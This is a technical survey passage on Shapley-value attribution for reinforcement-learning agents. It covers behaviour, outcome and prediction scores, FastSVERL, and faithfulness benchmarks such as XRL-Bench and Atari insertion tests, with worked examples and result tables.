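Direction and distance get equal scores throughout the table because either one is enough to tell the two junctions apart. Without the sign, the car would turn right with probability 0.5, since it turns right at half of the junctions it visits. Reading the sign raises this probability to 1 at the first junction, so each feature gets 0.25. The value estimate there falls from the average of 8.5 to 8, so each feature gets −0.25. The outcome scores there are zero because the return is 8 whichever way the car turns. At the second junction, a random turn would give an expected return of 4 (the average of 9 and −1). Reading the sign raises this to 9, so each feature gets 2.5.

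In 2023, Beechey and colleagues made the same point with a simpler example, in which a car turns left if it sees a sign and right if it doesn't, and both routes are equally good. The sign explains the turn but doesn't affect the length of the journey.

### A grid where the best action is always North

Their main example against explaining value estimates is a grid two squares wide and three high. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares, states 1 and 2. States 3 and 4 are above them, and the top row is the goal. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 10 for reaching the goal. The state features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$. The best action is North in every state, with Q-values of 8, 8, 9 and 9 in states 1 to 4.

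The agent visits the four states equally often. To explain the Q-value of going North from state 1, where $x=1$ and $y=1$, the analyst needs four averages:

- With neither coordinate known, the agent could be in any of the four states, and the average is 8.5.
- With only $x$ known, it could be in state 1 or 3, and the average is still 8.5.
- With only $y$ known, it could be in state 1 or 2, and the average is 8.
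- With both known, it is in state 1, and the Q-value is 8.

Learning $y$ lowers the estimate by 0.5 whether or not $x$ is already known, so

$$\phi_y=\tfrac12\bigl[(8-8.5)+(8-8.5)\bigr]=-0.5,\qquad \phi_x=\tfrac12\bigl[(8.5-8.5)+(8-8)\bigr]=0$$

Yet an agent that could not see $y$ would still go North and collect 8 points. The behaviour and outcome scores of both coordinates are zero in every state. The −0.5 correctly describes the estimate, since being in the bottom row is worse than average, but it does not mean that seeing $y$ harms the agent.

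Attributions for the value estimate can also miss a feature that matters. Suppose an agent plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the value estimate is 0 in every position that occurs. In the position Beechey and colleagues examine, the agent must play bottom centre to stop the opponent completing a line. The prediction scores are zero for all nine squares, including the two that hold the opponent's noughts. The outcome scores are highest for those two squares, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block and lose.

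These examples are deliberately extreme, with a policy or a value estimate that never varies, but the targets differ even without this. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues also built a random maze with 80 open squares and compared outcome and prediction scores in every state, and the two differed persistently.

### Why they object to earlier uses of SHAP

Before 2023, researchers had run SHAP on agents that control traffic lights, power grids, drones and docking ships. Some explained value estimates and others explained policies. Beechey and colleagues call this work "incorrect or incomplete", with different reasons for each.

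Attribution scores for a value estimate explain a prediction of the agent's return. The calculation removes a feature from the prediction's input while the agent still acts with every feature available, so the scores don't measure how much return the agent would lose without that feature. Reading them as an explanation of the agent's behaviour or performance is therefore a mistake.

Scores for a policy, including those for the robot arm, explain behaviour but are incomplete because they leave out its consequences. In one state of another small grid, $x$ contributed more than $y$ to the probability of the best action, but the two contributed equally to the return because knowing $x$ also made the worst action more likely.

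In the 2025 extension, Beechey and colleagues also object that some studies applied SHAP to the chosen action itself, even though the agent had only a few separate actions. SHAP averages outputs, and an average of action numbers is meaningless. If a program numbers the lander's left engine 1, its main engine 2 and its right engine 3, the average of "left" and "right" is "main". Explaining the probability of each action avoids the problem.

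They also criticise earlier work for filling in features off-manifold, but this criticism is weaker because there are arguments for and against that choice. "Incorrect" describes the interpretations better than the calculations. The 2025 extension itself treats most earlier uses as off-manifold versions of its behaviour and prediction targets, and none of those uses explained the return.

### Why signed contributions average to zero

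Beechey and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for any fixed action, a feature's behaviour scores average to exactly zero over all the states the agent visits. This holds for every feature and every policy, so the average cannot be used to rank features globally.

The proof is short. In each state, $v_s(C)$ is an average over the visited states that share the features in $C$. Averaging those averages over all visited states gives the overall probability of the action, whichever features $C$ contains. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to any coalition therefore cancels:

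$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p^{\pi}}\bigl[v_s(C\cup\{i\})-v_s(C)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\bigr]=0$$

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of marginal contributions, so it averages to zero too. In the main text, Beechey and colleagues attribute the result to the efficiency axiom, but efficiency alone implies only that the features' total averages to zero. The cancellation within each coalition makes the result hold for every feature separately.

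In the car example, the sign's direction contributes +0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, so these scores cancel when averaged. The prediction scores, −0.25 and +0.25, also cancel. Outcome scores need not cancel, and in this example they average 1.25.

Off-manifold scores also average to zero if the background data are the same states the analyst is explaining. With a single background state, swapping it with the explained state reverses the sign of every Shapley value. The average over all pairs of states includes each pair in both orders, so the scores cancel.

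A global ranking by signed averages therefore reflects only approximation error and differences between the two sets of states. The usual remedy is to average absolute values, which avoids the cancellation but doesn't show whether the agent benefits. Another option is to average the contributions to whichever action the agent takes, which gives +0.25 for the car's direction reading. A third is to average only over chosen states, such as all approaches to a junction.

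In 2023, Beechey and colleagues proposed a separate global score for the return, computed by hiding features in every state at once. In a grid with one detour, the score was 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$.

### What an agent does without a feature

Outcome scores depend on what the agent is assumed to do when it cannot see a feature. In the grid with the detour, for example, a wall blocks the way North from state 1, at the bottom left, so the agent must go East. North is best in every other state it visits. When the agent can see every feature, it collects 6 points from state 1.

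State 1 accounts for one seventh of the agent's steps, so when neither coordinate is known, the rule makes the agent go East with probability 1/7 and North with probability 6/7. The agent runs into the wall until it chooses East, which takes seven moves on average, and its return falls to 0. Knowing only $y$ raises the probability of East to 1/3 and the return to 4. Knowing only $x$ gives the full return of 6. The outcome scores are 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$.

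In state 2, to the right of state 1, $y$ has a score of about −0.17. The agent should go North there, but knowing only that it is in the bottom row makes East more likely, so knowing $y$ alone can be worse than knowing nothing about the state.

All of these numbers are calculated on the assumption that a partly blind agent picks actions at random, in proportion to how often each would be right. An agent that always took the most likely action would go North in state 1 forever, so its expected return would be minus infinity and the scores would be undefined.

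The on-manifold rule also assumes that the agent can infer hidden features from visible ones. In the car example, agent A follows only the sign's direction, while agent B can also use the distance. At the second junction, the outcome scores are 5 for direction and 0 for distance in agent A, but 2.5 for each in agent B. The on-manifold rule treats every car as agent B, because the two readings always occur together. It would give distance a score of 2.5 even for a network that never reads it, although painting over the distance on the sign would not change that car's outcome.

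Beechey and colleagues reply that trained networks rarely ignore an input completely. They also let analysts use the off-manifold rule instead. Under their preferred rule, an outcome score measures how much the information in a reading helps to reproduce the policy's choices.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) points out another limit of outcome scores, which can be zero for a feature that is central to how the environment works but doesn't affect the agent's choice. In the North-only grid, for example, the $y$ coordinate determines how many moves remain but scores zero. This is the intended result for a question about decisions, but someone looking for early warnings of a low return would need the prediction scores.

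### What the axioms leave open

The four Shapley axioms hold for each target separately, so they give no basis for choosing between targets. Attributions for different targets can differ even in the same state, as an example from the code-breaking game Mastermind shows. In the version that Beechey and colleagues use, the code has two letters, each A or B. The hidden code is AB, and the agent first guesses AA. The clue is that one letter is correct and in the right place, which leaves AB and BA as possibilities.

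This clue gets large positive scores for behaviour and outcome because it narrows down what to guess next. Its prediction score is strongly negative because the agent's prospects are worse than they would have been with a clue of zero, which would have left BB as the only possibility. Each of the three scores is a fair division of its own payoff.

The axioms also do not prevent people from misreading the scores. The 2023 paper analysed Taxi, a game in which the agent collects and delivers a passenger, and loses 10 points for trying to pick them up in the wrong place. In one state, the outcome score of the taxi's $y$ coordinate appeared much higher than that of $x$. Beechey and colleagues gave a plausible explanation, that a taxi observing only $x$ may attempt a pick-up in the wrong square, and that observing $y$ as well prevents this. Two years later they reported that they had accidentally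 swapped the two scores, and that $x$ contributed more. They say that their discussion was not entirely wrong, but had considered only some of the coalitions.

The researchers handled another surprise more carefully. In Minesweeper, where a player opens squares and tries to avoid hidden mines, two unopened squares that concealed mines had negative outcome scores. The researchers suspected that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it, so they checked the behaviour scores for that action, which were positive as expected. This is better evidence than the Taxi story because the behaviour scores could have contradicted the hypothesis. However, the check only compares one set of Shapley values with another, and neither paper tested whether the scores help people.

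A user may also want to explain something other than these three targets. Rachum and colleagues want to explain recurring habits, such as a car following others too closely. They propose expressing the habit as a number, for example the average probability that the car doesn't slow down when another is close ahead, and using it in place of the return in SVERL's global calculation. Shapley values would then divide that number among the features. Rachum and colleagues have not implemented this.

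Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, add uncertainty as a target, because two actions can have the same expected return when one is safe and the other a gamble. They split the variance of the return $G$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G\mid s_C,a)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(Q(S,a)\mid s_C\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid S,a)\mid s_C\bigr]$$

The first part of the uncertainty comes from the hidden features and disappears when the agent sees all of them. The second part comes from chance events, such as an opponent's random moves, and remains even then. Each part has its own Shapley values, so a reader can see which readings reduce which kind of uncertainty.

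### Learning the scores with neural networks

Exact computation is practical only in small environments. With $n$ features, each of the $2^n$ values of $v(C)$ is a sum over states, so the number of terms in one explanation is on the order of $2^n$ times the number of states. That is about 13,600 terms for a small Mastermind board with 8 features and 53 states, and about $2\times10^{22}$ for a board with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit at around 20 features. Explaining outcomes takes even more computation, because each pair of a state and a coalition defines a different policy with its own return to estimate.

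In November 2025, Beechey and Şimşek introduced FastSVERL, which learns these quantities. For behaviour, one network learns $v(C)$ from states with randomly masked features, and another learns the Shapley values. The same training works for prediction, with value estimates in place of action probabilities.

Outcomes need one more network, $V(s\mid s_e,C)$. It estimates the return from any state $s$ when the agent has only the features in $C$ each time it visits the explained state $s_e$. This single network replaces all the separate estimation problems. To train it, Beechey and Şimşek repeatedly draw a state $s_e$ and a coalition $C$, let the agent take a step, and reduce the squared error

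$$\bigl[r+\gamma V(s'\mid s_e,C)-V(s\mid s_e,C)\bigr]^2$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The estimate for one state thus moves towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next. A variant learns Q-values from steps recorded during the agent's original training. It learned faster in their tests, but it works only if those records cover the relevant states.

The Shapley network then minimises

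$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[v_s(C)-v_s(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s)\Bigr]^2$$

over visited states and coalitions drawn according to the Shapley kernel. This is KernelSHAP's regression, solved once for all states instead of afresh for each. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features, so that the scores add up. After training, one pass through the network explains a state.

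On the small Mastermind board, where exact values are available, the networks for behaviour, outcomes and outcome Shapley values all reached a mean squared error below 0.01 over 20 runs. That still allows a typical error of up to almost 0.1, which would be large compared with the car's behaviour scores of 0.25. Errors also carried over from one network to the next.

The number of training steps scaled well. In grids of varying size, it grew roughly polynomially with the number of states and hardly at all with the number of features. On Mastermind boards with 24, 30 and 36 features, the behaviour network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and its Shapley network 0.7 to 0.8 million, and neither number clearly increased with board size.

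Nobody can check the accuracy of the scores on these larger boards, and the training losses can't be used instead, because even exact Shapley values give a nonzero loss when features overlap. In the car with two interchangeable obstacle sensors, either sensor alone adds 0.8 to the braking probability but has a Shapley value of 0.4, so the loss at the exact solution is $0.4^2=0.16$.

Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to do without the second network. For each coalition, they draw one visited state that shares the known features and use the action probability in that state in place of $v(C)$. Single draws are noisy but correct on average. On the small board, this halved the total training time for behaviour scores and was as accurate as using exact values of $v(C)$. It saved little for outcomes, where estimating returns takes most of the computation.

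The explanation networks can learn alongside an agent that is still improving. Their errors jumped when the agent improved quickly if they had one or two updates for each agent update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50.

Beechey and Şimşek have no proof that the outcome network converges, did not record how much computing power they used, and ran no user study. Their experiments used environments with discrete states. Estimating which states occur together is harder in Lunar Lander, where most readings vary continuously.

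Farhadyar and colleagues independently tested the idea behind FastSVERL, but not FastSVERL itself. They trained a separate network to predict an agent's value estimates from masked inputs, computed Shapley values from it using every coalition, and compared them with exact ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.63 in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, 0.49 against a mostly perfect one and 0.66 in Minesweeper. These modest correlations are compatible with a low squared error, because many squares have scores near zero and tiny errors can reorder them. Part of the disagreement may also come from testing on states that an optimal player visits, when the network had learned from states its own agent visited.

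Their alternative builds the masking into the agent. One network learns to predict the hidden features and estimate returns, and the agent uses it both to act and to generate explanations. Its correlations were 0.67, 0.67 and 0.80. These are improvements, but the method is less general because the agent must be trained this way from the start. An engineer with a finished policy would have to train a new one.

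## Tests that alter recorded inputs and watch the policy's output

Farhadyar and colleagues checked their scores against exact Shapley values. A close match shows that the calculation is accurate, but does not show whether the scores reflect what drives the policy. To test that, researchers commonly remove the supposedly critical features and measure how far the agent's performance falls (*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

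Offline tests take less computation because they don't require running the game again. The researcher records states while the agent acts, alters some features in each state, and passes the altered states through the network. These tests show only the immediate effect on the output, not what would have happened next in the game.

### Hiding features and keeping them

The simplest offline test hides the top-ranked features. If they matter, the output should change a lot. The opposite test keeps the top-ranked features and hides the rest, in which case the output should barely change. For a set $R$ of features that an explanation picks out, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the two measures as

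$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(s)-f(s_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(s)-f(s_R)$$

where $s_{\setminus R}$ is the state without the features in $R$ and $s_R$ is the state with only those features. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

These measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.1 when all its sensors are off. The probability rises by 0.5 if at least one of two obstacle sensors is on, and by another 0.3 if a rain sensor is on. All three sensors are on, so the car brakes with probability 0.9. One explanation names the first obstacle sensor and another names the rain sensor.

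| Feature named | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First obstacle sensor | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Rain sensor | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The rain sensor scores better on comprehensiveness, but an obstacle sensor scores better on sufficiency. The exact Shapley values are 0.3 for the rain sensor and 0.25 for each obstacle sensor, so even a perfectly calculated SHAP ranking puts the rain sensor first and does worse on sufficiency here.

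Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a measure must justify it by the explanation's purpose. An engineer worried about a broken sensor should hide one feature at a time, while someone who wants to know which reading is enough to make the car brake should keep one feature at a time and hide the others.

### Adding a little noise

A noise test disturbs the top-ranked features slightly and leaves the others alone. The prediction gap is the average change in the output:

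$$\mathrm{PG}(k)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\,|f(s)-f(s')|\,\bigr]$$

The state $s'$ is a copy of the recorded state with random noise on $k$ features. The gap between the policy's outputs on the two states should be large when the noise is on the top $k$ features by attribution and small when it is on the bottom $k$.

This test favours gradients. If the noise on each feature is independent, Gaussian and small, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the network is roughly linear over the disturbed range and

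$$\mathrm{PG}(k)\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{i\in T_k}\Bigl(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}\Bigr)^2}$$

where $T_k$ is the set of disturbed features. Ranking the features by the size of their gradients therefore gives the largest possible gap for every $k$. The test also shares the blind spot of plain gradients when a policy is already certain of its action.

Both kinds of test use only the order of the features, so doubling one score would make no difference if the order stayed the same. Infidelity, the third measure that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, also checks the sizes. It compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

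$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i\phi_i I_i-\bigl[f(s)-f(s-I)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$I$ is the amount subtracted from each feature, and the researcher decides which amounts to try. That decision largely settles which method will win. For on-off readings like the car's sensors, the scores with the lowest error are as follows:

| Alterations in the test | Scores with the lowest error |
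|---|---|
| Very small independent noise | The gradient |
| Switching off one reading at a time | The drop in output for each reading, as in occlusion |
| Switching off random groups, weighted by the Shapley kernel | The Shapley values |

The last row is KernelSHAP's own regression, applied to hidden readings instead of known ones. A researcher can make any of the three methods win by choosing the matching alterations. In a plainer case from Sarpong and Commey, some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, so methods designed to satisfy that condition pass automatically.

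### Seven methods on four numeric tasks

Xiong and colleagues ran masking and noise tests on policies in their 2024 benchmark, XRL-Bench. Its four numeric tasks are Lunar Lander, Cart Pole, Flappy Bird and *Dunk City Dynasty*. The Cart Pole agent gets four readings and pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The Flappy Bird agent gets 12 readings and decides whether to flap. *Dunk City Dynasty*, a commercial basketball game, has 520 readings and 52 actions. The researchers trained one agent per task and recorded between 18,889 and 219,392 of its states and actions.

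They compared TabularSHAP, which runs TreeSHAP on a tree model that imitates the policy, with six methods that work on the policy itself. Their masking test sets readings to zero and counts how often the policy still picks the same action:

$$\mathrm{AIM}(k)=\Pr\bigl[\hat a(s_{\setminus T_k})=\hat a(s)\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{AUM}(k)=\Pr\bigl[\hat a(s_{\setminus B_k})=\hat a(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat a(s)$ is the policy's action in state $s$, and $T_k$ and $B_k$ are the top and bottom $k$ features. AIM should be low and AUM high. The noise test gives two prediction gaps, PGI for the top features and PGU for the bottom ones. PGI should be high and PGU low. Each published score summarises the results over all values of $k$.

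The table shows results for Lunar Lander and Cart Pole. In each cell, the first number is for the features a method ranks highest and the second is for those it ranks lowest.

| Method | Masking, Lunar Lander | Masking, Cart Pole | Noise, Lunar Lander | Noise, Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 / 0.693 | 0.134 / 0.960 | 5.258 / 4.895 | 0.452 / 0.522 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 / 0.663 | 0.377 / 0.740 | 5.988 / 4.321 | 0.651 / 0.324 |
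| GradientSHAP | 0.203 / 0.614 | 0.268 / 0.827 | 5.963 / 4.317 | 0.655 / 0.312 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 / 0.618 | 0.260 / 0.837 | 5.930 / 4.375 | 0.654 / 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.323 / 0.472 | 0.613 / 0.564 | 6.179 / 3.755 | 0.646 / 0.329 |
| SARFA | 0.388 / 0.363 | 0.602 / 0.558 | 4.953 / 5.169 | 0.503 / 0.569 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.382 / 0.353 | 0.556 / 0.574 | 4.847 / 5.528 | 0.411 / 0.569 |

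TabularSHAP has the best result on seven of the eight masking scores across the four tasks. SARFA narrowly beats it on the eighth, the AUM score in Flappy Bird (0.573 against 0.566). Some of TabularSHAP's wins are also narrow. On *Dunk City Dynasty*, its AIM is 0.214 against LIME's 0.215, a difference that means little with one agent and no error bars.

The methods rank differently on the noise test. LIME does best on four of the eight noise scores, integrated gradients on two, and GradientSHAP and TabularSHAP on one each. Xiong and colleagues suggest that LIME does well because, like the noise test, it alters the inputs and measures the effect on one chosen action.

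XRL-Bench has no random ranking as a baseline, but the pairs of numbers provide a rough substitute. If a method ranked the features at random, its top and bottom features would be equally important on average, so the two numbers would be about the same. SARFA does worse than a random ranking would in both tests on Lunar Lander and Cart Pole. Noise sensitivity does worse in both tests on Lunar Lander and in the noise test on Cart Pole. This may be partly because it relies on blurring, which makes sense for neighbouring pixels but hardly for neighbouring readings such as height and speed.

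### Why the masking winner fails the noise test on Cart Pole

TabularSHAP has by far the best masking scores on Cart Pole, but its ranking does worse than a random one on the noise test. Adding noise to the readings it ranks highest moves the policy's output by 0.452, less than the 0.522 from adding noise to those it ranks lowest.

Xiong and colleagues blame the noise test, arguing that noise of different sizes and directions has unpredictable effects near a complicated decision boundary. Another possible reason is that the two tests measure different outputs. The masking test counts how often the action changes, whereas the noise test on Cart Pole measures how far the chosen action's Q-value moves, because the policy there is a network that estimates Q-values.

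A simplified cart shows how much this can matter. Let $x$ be its distance from the centre of the track and $\theta$ the angle of the pole, and suppose the Q-values are

$$Q(\text{right})=50-20x+2\theta,\qquad Q(\text{left})=50-20x-2\theta$$

Only the angle $\theta$ determines which action is better. Setting $\theta$ to zero leaves the two actions tied, while setting $x$ to zero never changes the choice. But adding noise to $x$ moves the Q-value ten times as far as adding the same amount to $\theta$. A ranking that puts the angle first therefore fails the noise test, even though it correctly identifies the input that determines the action.

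TabularSHAP's tree model is trained on the policy's actions and not on its Q-values, so it would tend to produce this kind of ranking. Xiong and colleagues did not test this explanation. Repeating the noise test with the advantage as the output would be one way to check it.

### Zeros, ranking rules and the imitator

In Cart Pole, as in Lunar Lander, zeros are valid readings. Together they describe a motionless cart in the middle of the track with its pole upright. Setting the angle to zero therefore gives the policy the reading for an upright pole instead of withholding the angle. If the pole is already almost upright, the change has little effect even on a policy that relies heavily on the angle.

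The Flappy Bird results show how much zeros can disrupt a policy. The recorded agent did nothing about ten times as often as it flapped, so a masked policy that never flapped would still match its actions about 91% of the time. The published scores range from 0.33 to 0.63, so zeros must often have made the policy flap. For the six methods other than TabularSHAP, hiding the top-ranked readings preserved the action more often than hiding the bottom-ranked ones. An agent trained from the start to act with features missing, like the one Farhadyar and colleagues trained, would avoid this problem, but the agents in XRL-Bench were not trained this way.

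It is also unclear how to rank negative scores. If three readings score +0.3, −0.5 and +0.1, the second ranks first by absolute value but last by signed value. Xiong and colleagues calculated every result both ways and kept the better one. SARFA and noise sensitivity produce only positive scores, so this choice could not improve their results. The better rule may also differ between tests or tasks, but someone using the scores on a new agent has to choose a rule in advance. The published numbers are therefore somewhat optimistic for the five methods with negative scores.

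TabularSHAP explains the imitator, so its feature ranking may not hold for the original policy. The masking test alters the original policy's inputs, so a good result is evidence that the ranking carries over. The evidence is limited because masking tests only the order of the features, and Xiong and colleagues do not report how often the imitator and the policy choose the same action. They also describe how TabularSHAP helped engineers trace a bug in a game bot, but a ranking can be useful for debugging even if another ranking is more faithful.

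### Images, stability and running times

XRL-Bench compares five methods on the Atari games Breakout and Pong, leaving out TabularSHAP and LIME. In Breakout, blacking out the pixels that DeepSHAP ranks highest left the action unchanged 16% of the time, compared with 63% for the pixels it ranks lowest. SARFA's figures were 25% and 27%, close to what a random ranking would produce.

In Pong, the masking test hardly separates the methods, because blacking out even the lowest-ranked pixels severely disrupts the agent. The scores for those pixels range from 0.148 to 0.169, and picking among Pong's six actions at random would score about 0.167.

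Some rankings are the same whether the test masks inputs or adds noise to them. On Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Breakout, DeepSHAP beats SARFA and noise sensitivity on all four scores. Masking and noise favour different methods, so this is better evidence for DeepSHAP than a win on either test alone.

XRL-Bench also measures stability, meaning how much the scores change when the state changes slightly. Its relative input stability compares the percentage change in the scores $e$ with the percentage change in the state, and takes the worst case among nearby states:

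$$\mathrm{RIS}(s)=\max_{s'}\frac{\bigl\lVert (e_s-e_{s'})/e_s\bigr\rVert_p}{\max\bigl(\lVert (s-s')/s\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

The formula divides feature by feature inside the bars, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values mean more stable scores. Xiong and colleagues found DeepSHAP the most stable method on Lunar Lander (2.6), Flappy Bird (7.4) and Pong (0.04); integrated gradients on Cart Pole (13.7) and Breakout (0.1); and TabularSHAP on *Dunk City Dynasty* (1.0). SARFA and noise sensitivity both scored above 54 on Cart Pole.

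Stability is a weak sign of quality. A method that gave every state the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. When a policy switches abruptly from coasting to firing an engine, its explanations should change abruptly too. The formula is also sensitive to small changes in scores near zero, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1.

Attribution methods that rely on random sampling can give different results for the same state. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compares SHAP and LIME outside reinforcement learning, reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between two LIME runs on the same inputs with different random seeds. Grouping one feature's values into bins while keeping the seed fixed had less effect, with correlations of at least 0.986. A stability test for LIME should therefore first repeat the method on identical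 states to measure how much of the variation comes from LIME itself.

Running times depend heavily on the number of features. On Lunar Lander, all seven methods took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation on a 16-core desktop computer. On *Dunk City Dynasty*, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds, while GradientSHAP and LIME took around 10 seconds. On Breakout, DeepSHAP was the fastest method, at 0.234 seconds. TabularSHAP also requires a trained imitator first.

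### Restoring the screen for Atari agents

Huber and colleagues compared five methods in 2022 with an insertion test. The test starts with a fully covered screen and uncovers the pixels in order of importance, 84 at a time, until the whole 84-by-84 screen is visible. After each step, they recorded the agent's output for the action being explained. If a method's map ranks the decisive pixels first, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large. They preferred inserting pixels to deleting them because they thought deletion was too similar to how the five methods produce their maps.

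They trained an agent on each of four games: Pac-Man (in its *Ms. Pac-Man* version), Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. For each game they tested 1,000 states, covering the screen once with black and once with random pixel values. They also measured two outputs:

$$g_Q(I_t)=\frac{q(I_t,a)}{q(I,a)},\qquad g_A(I_t)=q(I_t,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}q(I_t,a')$$

$I$ is the full screen, $I_t$ is the partly uncovered screen, $a$ is the action being explained and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The first output is the Q-value relative to its value on the full screen, which depends partly on how promising the whole situation is. The second is the advantage, which removes whatever the actions' Q-values have in common. If uncovering the score display raises every Q-value by 10, the first output rises and the second stays the same.

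The Pac-Man results depend heavily on which output is measured and how pixels are covered. Two rows come from a follow-up in which the researchers changed how occlusion and SARFA hide pixels. The last row is for maps of random numbers.

| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
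| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

When the inputs are covered with black, occlusion scores best for the Q-value and SARFA scores best for the advantage. This fits how they work, since occlusion measures changes in the Q-value and SARFA looks for changes specific to one action. The maps show the same difference. In Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score display as relevant, while the other methods' maps often did. The score is a good guide to how the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

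On random covering, the black versions of occlusion and SARFA scored below a random map. Occlusion with grey and SARFA with blur did well on random covering, but on black covering they scored about the same as a random map or lower. Grey may suit random covering because random pixel values average to mid-grey. Huber and colleagues conclude that a map made this way shows how sensitive the agent is to one type of alteration. Black is close to the background of most Atari games, so a map made with black shows which objects would matter if they disappeared.

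RISE came closest to working in every condition, but it was well behind the best method in each. Breakout was an exception to the general pattern, with versions of LIME leading on most measures, although the results also varied most from state to state.

In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps narrowly beat all the originally tuned methods for the advantage with random covering. In Space Invaders, the random maps scored 0.89 and the best method 0.87, with standard deviations of about 4 across the 1,000 states. Even if the states were independent, the uncertainty in each average would be about 0.13, so it is safer to conclude that the methods did no better than chance in this condition. In the follow-up, grey occlusion and blurred SARFA scored slightly higher than the random maps in both games, with about 1.0 in Space Invaders and 0.7 in Frostbite.

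Some high scores also look suspicious. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, when the full screen is visible, so an area of 3.08 means that many partly blank Pac-Man screens had far higher Q-values than the complete one. The researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to scale each curve to run from 0 to 1. In some states the agent gave the fully covered screen a higher value than the original, so the scaling turned the curve upside down. These screens are nothing like those in training, so a large area may partly reflect how strange the inputs produced by a map are.

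The tuning also affects the comparison. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them with the insertion test, using ten selected states and a limit of three seconds per map. For occlusion, they chose black squares two pixels wide. A method tuned on a test should do well on it, so the failures with random covering are more striking than the wins with black. Still, the researchers had a good reason to tune this way, because the usual alternative, adjusting the settings until the maps look right, rewards plausibility.

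Finer maps took longer to compute. Occlusion with black squares took about 11 seconds per map when the squares were one pixel wide, 2.8 seconds at two pixels and 0.7 at four. The slowest version of LIME took up to 34 seconds.

### Randomising the weights

Another test, called a sanity check, keeps the input unchanged and replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. Huber and colleagues did this layer by layer and compared each new map with the original using three measures of similarity. They first confirmed that pairs of random maps scored close to zero on all three.

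Most methods passed. LIME's maps kept similar outlines after randomisation, but this is probably harmless, because LIME divides a given screen into the same regions whatever the weights are, so the edges between regions stay in place. Its other two similarity scores changed.

The exception was noise sensitivity, the blurring method whose maps depended little on the output layer. Occlusion's maps depended on it much more, although both methods hide one small area at a time. To find out why, Huber and colleagues made two modified versions of noise sensitivity. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but measuring only the chosen action's Q-value, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

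The formula explains why this repair works. Suppose the Q-values are a weighted sum of the signals in the last hidden layer, with weights $W$. If hiding an area changes those signals by $\Delta h$, noise sensitivity gives the area a score of $\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. For independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\Bigr]=\tfrac12\,|A|\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

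The randomised map therefore still shows how strongly each area affects the hidden layer. Summing over actions hides much of how the output layer uses those signals. The chosen action's Q-value changes by $w_a\cdot\Delta h$, where $w_a$ contains only that action's weights, so new weights can change the size and sign of the effect.

Passing a sanity check is weak evidence that an attribution method works. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of pixels would also pass, because the pattern would change with the weights. Huber and colleagues therefore used the checks only to identify methods that don't work, and did not tune any settings to improve the results.

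### Comparisons on policies since 2025

Newer studies of policies extend the two benchmarks to other tasks and tests. The closest to those benchmarks is *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, in which gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT nearly tied on delivery-route policies but differed on which kind of input mattered. For one type of network, plain gradients gave about 60% of the credit to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows.

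The study describes the methods as equally faithful despite this disagreement, but the test altered whole stops, so it could not check claims about capacity or time windows. Checking those would require altering one kind of input across all stops. For all six policies, altering the top three stops reduced the log-probability of the chosen action less than altering the top one, which casts doubt on the idea that hiding more should always have a larger effect.

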